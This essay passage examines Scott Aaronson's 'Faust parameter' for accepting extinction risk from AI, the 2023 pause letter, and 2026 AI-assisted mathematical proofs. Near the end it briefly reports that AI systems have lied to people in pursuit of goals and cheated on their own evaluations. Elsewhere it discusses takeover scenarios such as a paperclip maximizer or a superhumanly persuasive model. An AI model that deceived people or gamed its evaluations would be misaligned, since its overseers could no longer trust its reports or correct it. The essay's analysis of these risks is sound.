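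The calculation changes if the prize is a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Someone who dies during the wait then loses almost all the life they could have had, so a year's delay is worthwhile only if it removes nearly 2.5 percentage points of risk, which is more than the entire risk in a 2% gamble. In Bostrom's fuller models, too, launching as soon as possible is best when the initial risk is low, unless safety work is advancing so quickly that a delay of a couple of months would help. Someone who hopes AI will save their life therefore has much more reason to hurry than someone who wants only the answers.

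## From the parameter to a decision about pausing AI

Choosing a policy requires an estimate of the extinction risk as well as a Faust parameter. The simple rule is to go ahead if the estimate is below the parameter. This works only if the answers are AI's only benefit and refusing the gamble means never getting them. In practice, AI could bring other benefits, and a pause only postpones the gamble.

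### The charge of inconsistency

The commenter who called Aaronson's position inconsistent in February was applying the simple rule with a risk of at least 0.3, fifteen times the 0.02 Aaronson might tolerate. But Aaronson had never agreed with that estimate, so they disagreed about how large the risk was.

In comment 73, a less pessimistic reader who worked in AI recalled first putting the probability of doom at about 40%, then lowering it to about 10% after reading the counterarguments. Even 10% is five times Aaronson's threshold, so Aaronson needed a good reason to think the risk was much lower.

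His March estimate of about 2% matched that threshold, so for the answers alone he would have been roughly indifferent. AI's chance of saving humanity tipped the balance, and "all considered" he came down in favour of proceeding with extreme caution. (The first commenter asked how extreme caution differed from the regular kind.)

The earlier formula can include this extra benefit. Let b be the probability that something other than AI destroys humanity if nobody develops AI further. Suppose that developing it adds r to the probability of extinction and takes away s by preventing other disasters. If a catastrophe leaves nothing of value and the answers multiply the value of the future by K, proceeding is worthwhile when

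(1 − b − r + s)K ≥ 1 − b

For someone with a Faust parameter of 0.02, this simplifies to r − s ≤ 0.02(1 − b). If r and s are both 2%, AI doesn't change humanity's chance of survival, and even slight curiosity is reason enough to proceed. If r is 30%, as the commenter believed, AI would need a more than 28% chance of saving humanity from extinction. The risk of extinction from other causes would have to be at least that large, since AI can only save humanity if it would otherwise go extinct.

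This may be too generous to Aaronson's argument. He didn't say that humanity would go extinct without AI in the cases where AI saves it, and saving humanity from a smaller disaster would offset less of the risk.

### Why he thought the risk was low

Part of Aaronson's optimism came from his doubts about the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any goal. He accepted that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as a brilliant person can care only about heroin. But he thought someone would normally have to work to make intelligence and goals diverge that much. He called his view the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", meaning that intelligence and goals can diverge a long way but aren't fully independent.

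Aaronson's main evidence was that education has improved people's goals as well as their abilities. He credited it with helping to end slavery and emancipate women, though he conceded that the world would be better if A. Q. Khan had never learned to build nuclear weapons. In the usual story, the paperclip maximizer understands moral philosophy better than any human but never uses it to question its goal. Aaronson thought this was possible but should not be assumed. He also pointed out that ChatGPT has no single obvious goal, and that future systems might have partial or changeable goals.

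He even described the Second World War as a test of the thesis, and said the more moral side won partly because it attracted better scientists. This is weak evidence, because the winning side included Stalin. Everyone who fought was also human, with the same evolved capacity for sympathy that education can build on, and an AI might have nothing similar.

The commenter Guy Gauvin raised this problem by distinguishing between knowing moral facts and internalising them. He compared a language model to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent replies by following rules. Aaronson correctly answered that the room is supposed to be indistinguishable from a real Chinese speaker, but this doesn't resolve Gauvin's worry, since a model could give excellent answers about ethics and still act badly. Tennyson Bardwell, a student in Aaronson's 2026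 course on AI alignment, later made a related argument that people's everyday habits, such as telling white lies or eating animals, should make us doubt that goodness emerges in every sufficiently intelligent agent.

Aaronson said his other reason was emotional. On a visit to the Bay Area, his rationalist friends kept asking why he wasn't more terrified. He realised that, put simply, they believed a cleverer being had arrived and people should destroy it before it destroyed them. This reminded him of the bullies who had tormented him at school, and of the administrators who had held him back before he left for college at 15. He had spent his life opposing people who feared the intelligence of others, and now his friends were asking him to "play the bully this time".

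Another commenter, flergalwit, gave a good reply under one of Aaronson's later posts. Almost everyone thinks it would be wrong to breed a race of designer babies whose abilities dwarf everyone else's. But if someone did it anyway, the children would deserve to be treated well, and it would be wrong to resent them for their abilities. So a person can oppose creating a superior mind without being a bully, because a bully attacks somebody who already exists.

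Aaronson's aversion also isn't evidence of how likely an AI is to kill people. It could affect how bad he would find that outcome, because he wrote that in a war between humans and a godlike alien he didn't yet know whose side he was on. If he thought a future belonging to the AI would be worth half as much as a human one, the value he places on the answers would justify a risk of about 3.9% instead of 2%. Similarly, one reader of the February post was much more willing to lose to an AI with some wonder and curiosity than to a paperclip maximizer.

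### The pause letter

The open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month moratorium on scaling up models such as GPT-4, by government order if necessary. Over a thousand people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Yudkowsky argued in *TIME* that the letter didn't go nearly far enough. He wanted a complete shutdown until researchers had solved the alignment problem, with military strikes on data centres if needed.

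Aaronson responded on 30 March in *If AI scaling is to be shut down, let it be for a coherent reason*. GPT-4 had impressed him enough that treating AI with extreme caution seemed "far from absurd", and he thought advanced AI might eventually need the same sorts of safeguards as nuclear weapons. A single major human tragedy caused by a generative model might be enough to make him support a pause. Before joining, though, Aaronson had four questions for the signatories:

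- Would the same reasoning have justified pausing the printing press, radio or the Internet?
- Why six months, and not six weeks or six years?
- How would anyone know when it was safe to resume?
- Had the signatories been ridiculing GPT as unimpressive until about a week earlier?

Aaronson thought Yudkowsky's camp could answer all four. In their view, AI differs from earlier technologies because it could become to us what we are to orangutans. They consider six months far too short but better than nothing, and they would let scaling resume once people understand their AIs well enough to explain mathematically why the systems won't do anything bad. GPT-4 frightens them because it is extremely impressive. Aaronson was more puzzled by signatories who mocked both GPT and the idea of an AI apocalypse. One friend explained that researchers kept writing safety papers about a model, and then OpenAI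 would release the next one. Aaronson joked that six months was just long enough to get papers into AI conferences, even if it might not save civilisation.

Aaronson still saw too many gaps in the story that begins with training GPT-5 and ends with the death of his children and everyone else. He could just as easily imagine GPT-5 leading to the world being saved, and he didn't see why the first story should be "1000x or 1,000,000x likelier". A commenter called Pat replied that it didn't have to be, since even a 50% chance of doom would justify Yudkowsky's plan. Someone with Aaronson's Faust parameter would stop at a much smaller chance of doom, unless the hope that AI would save the world offset it.

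Aaronson did not mention the parameter in this post, but it gives a rough way to judge the letter. By the earlier calculation, a person with a parameter of 0.02 loses about 0.025% of the value of their remaining life if AI is delayed by six months. If other disasters pose a 10% risk to humanity per century, the risk in any six months is about 0.05%. So even if AI could have prevented all those disasters, the pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by a tenth of a percentage point. This leaves out the people whom AI might have cured in the meantime, and counting them would weaken the case for a pause.

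It is less clear whether the pause would have lowered the risk at all. Henry Kautz, another commenter, expected a government moratorium to last for years and deprive American and European AI research of money while China kept going. Alexis Hunt preferred an 18-month pause specifically for writing regulations. A good argument for a pause needs a plan like this for using the time. Hunt also criticised Aaronson's test of waiting for a major tragedy, because AI might do most of its harm in ways that show up only in statistics.

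Aaronson's next post, *Quips are what I've got*, was partly a reply to a commenter who kept insisting that GPT was a hoax. If it was, Aaronson wrote, there was no reason to pause AI, because a mere parrot would never form a plan to take over the world. He then admitted that he had no belief system for deciding questions as large as whether to pause. When intelligent people confidently disagreed about the future of civilisation, he could switch between their perspectives, but he had no confident worldview of his own. He mostly had quips and jokes. When he was an undergraduate at Cornell, his housemates gave him a scathing review for contributing clever quips to house meetings without advancing the agenda.

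He told readers who disliked the post to consider it an April Fools' joke, but it seems sincere. The post also suggests that he never meant the 0.02 as half of a formula for setting policy. Someone who used the simple rule would have a system for deciding whether to pause, even if their estimate was a guess.

### Do danger and answers arrive together?

In the same discussion, a commenter called De Morgan found it hard to believe that chatbots were both a galactic leap and benign. Aaronson replied that he had claimed only that they were one or the other. He had drawn a similar dichotomy in February, in which a model that couldn't prove the Riemann Hypothesis also seemed unable to invent world-ending nanotechnology.

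The dichotomy supports the Faust wager in two ways. It suggests that any model dangerous enough to destroy the world could also provide answers, so people would at least be taking the risk for something. It also provides a warning sign, since people could feel fairly safe from the nanotechnology scenario as long as AI could not solve the Riemann Hypothesis.

Both are open to the objection that a model could do great damage as a con artist without any mathematical talent. Adam Treat, who had worked on chess engines, added the worry that people might not notice if a model became superhumanly persuasive, whereas they can tell that a chess engine is superhuman because it wins. Such a model could be very dangerous and still offer no answers to humanity's greatest questions, in which case the Faust parameter would give no reason to accept any risk from it.

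The warning sign came on 20 November 2026, when Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released his proof. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes him as saying he discovered it "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separate proof checkers had accepted it.

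*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Yudkowsky called the Riemann Hypothesis the mathematical result people had named in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He compared the announcement to a private company saying it had produced a million tons of enriched uranium. But Williams also considers that the ability may not extend far beyond fields like mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

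Aaronson's dichotomy can't settle this, because it doesn't imply that a model able to prove the hypothesis is dangerous. His nine-year-old son made a similar inference in October, after OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results. The boy thought the company shouldn't release the model, because if it could solve all those problems, "it can't possibly be safe".

The proof should still make a believer in the dichotomy more worried. Suppose that in early November someone saw a 10% chance that AI would prove the hypothesis by the end of the year, and a 0.1% chance that a model capable of inventing the nanotechnology would exist by then. If any such model would also have produced the proof, then learning of the proof raises that 0.1% to 1%, a tenfold increase that still leaves a 99% chance that no such model exists.

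Even that may be too large an increase, because Aaronson was imagining a model that could prove the Riemann Hypothesis on its own, and Claude had help. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a report that Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

### What he has said since

Aaronson became much more worried about AI after 2023. In his 2025 post on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he noted that AI systems had already lied to people in pursuit of a goal and cheated on their own evaluations, as Yudkowsky had warned. He thought any empirically minded person should move towards Yudkowsky's position, and wished he had done so earlier. He still doubted that intelligence and goals were independent in practice, and suspected that practical bottlenecks would slow world-eating nanotechnology. But he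 thought readers who agreed with only a quarter of the book would still conclude that governments should be more cautious, and that citizens should press them to be if they weren't.

In the comments, Aaronson defended one part of his old scepticism. He still thought it had been fair to ask Yudkowsky's followers in 2008 what they wanted him to do, even if they were right. By 2025 he thought the question had straightforward answers, such as regulation for safety and transparency and more alignment research.

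In February 2026, Aaronson (2026) announced that he was hosting a talk by Soares at the University of Texas, but did not give his own view on the risk. That autumn he began teaching the alignment course, which he described as effectively "Yudkowsky Studies" and the most important course he could teach.

By then AI was solving problems that he and his colleagues had spent years on. In August, Aaronson told the many people writing to him that he knew about the latest results (*Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, 2026). In October, OpenAI's release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on since about 2009. Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the model had solved about a tenth of the roughly 4,000 open problems it attempted, using about three hours of computing on each. In November he announced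 an AI proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture.

He still welcomed the answers, and he rejected the idea that companies should leave open problems for mathematicians to enjoy. But he wanted mathematicians and computer scientists to press AI companies to pace their progress, work out alignment and prevent "a catastrophe for our whole civilization".

Aaronson does not seem to have revised his figure of 0.02. He repeated it in March 2023, and neither his 2025 post on the book nor his October 2026 posts on AI and mathematics give a new figure for the risk he would accept. He could have become more cautious without changing it. If he now thought AI had a 5% chance of causing extinction and still only a 2% chance of preventing it, a Faust parameter of 0.02 would imply that he should favor stopping. The answers AI has already found can't justify taking further risks, because people will keep them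 even if no one builds a more powerful model.
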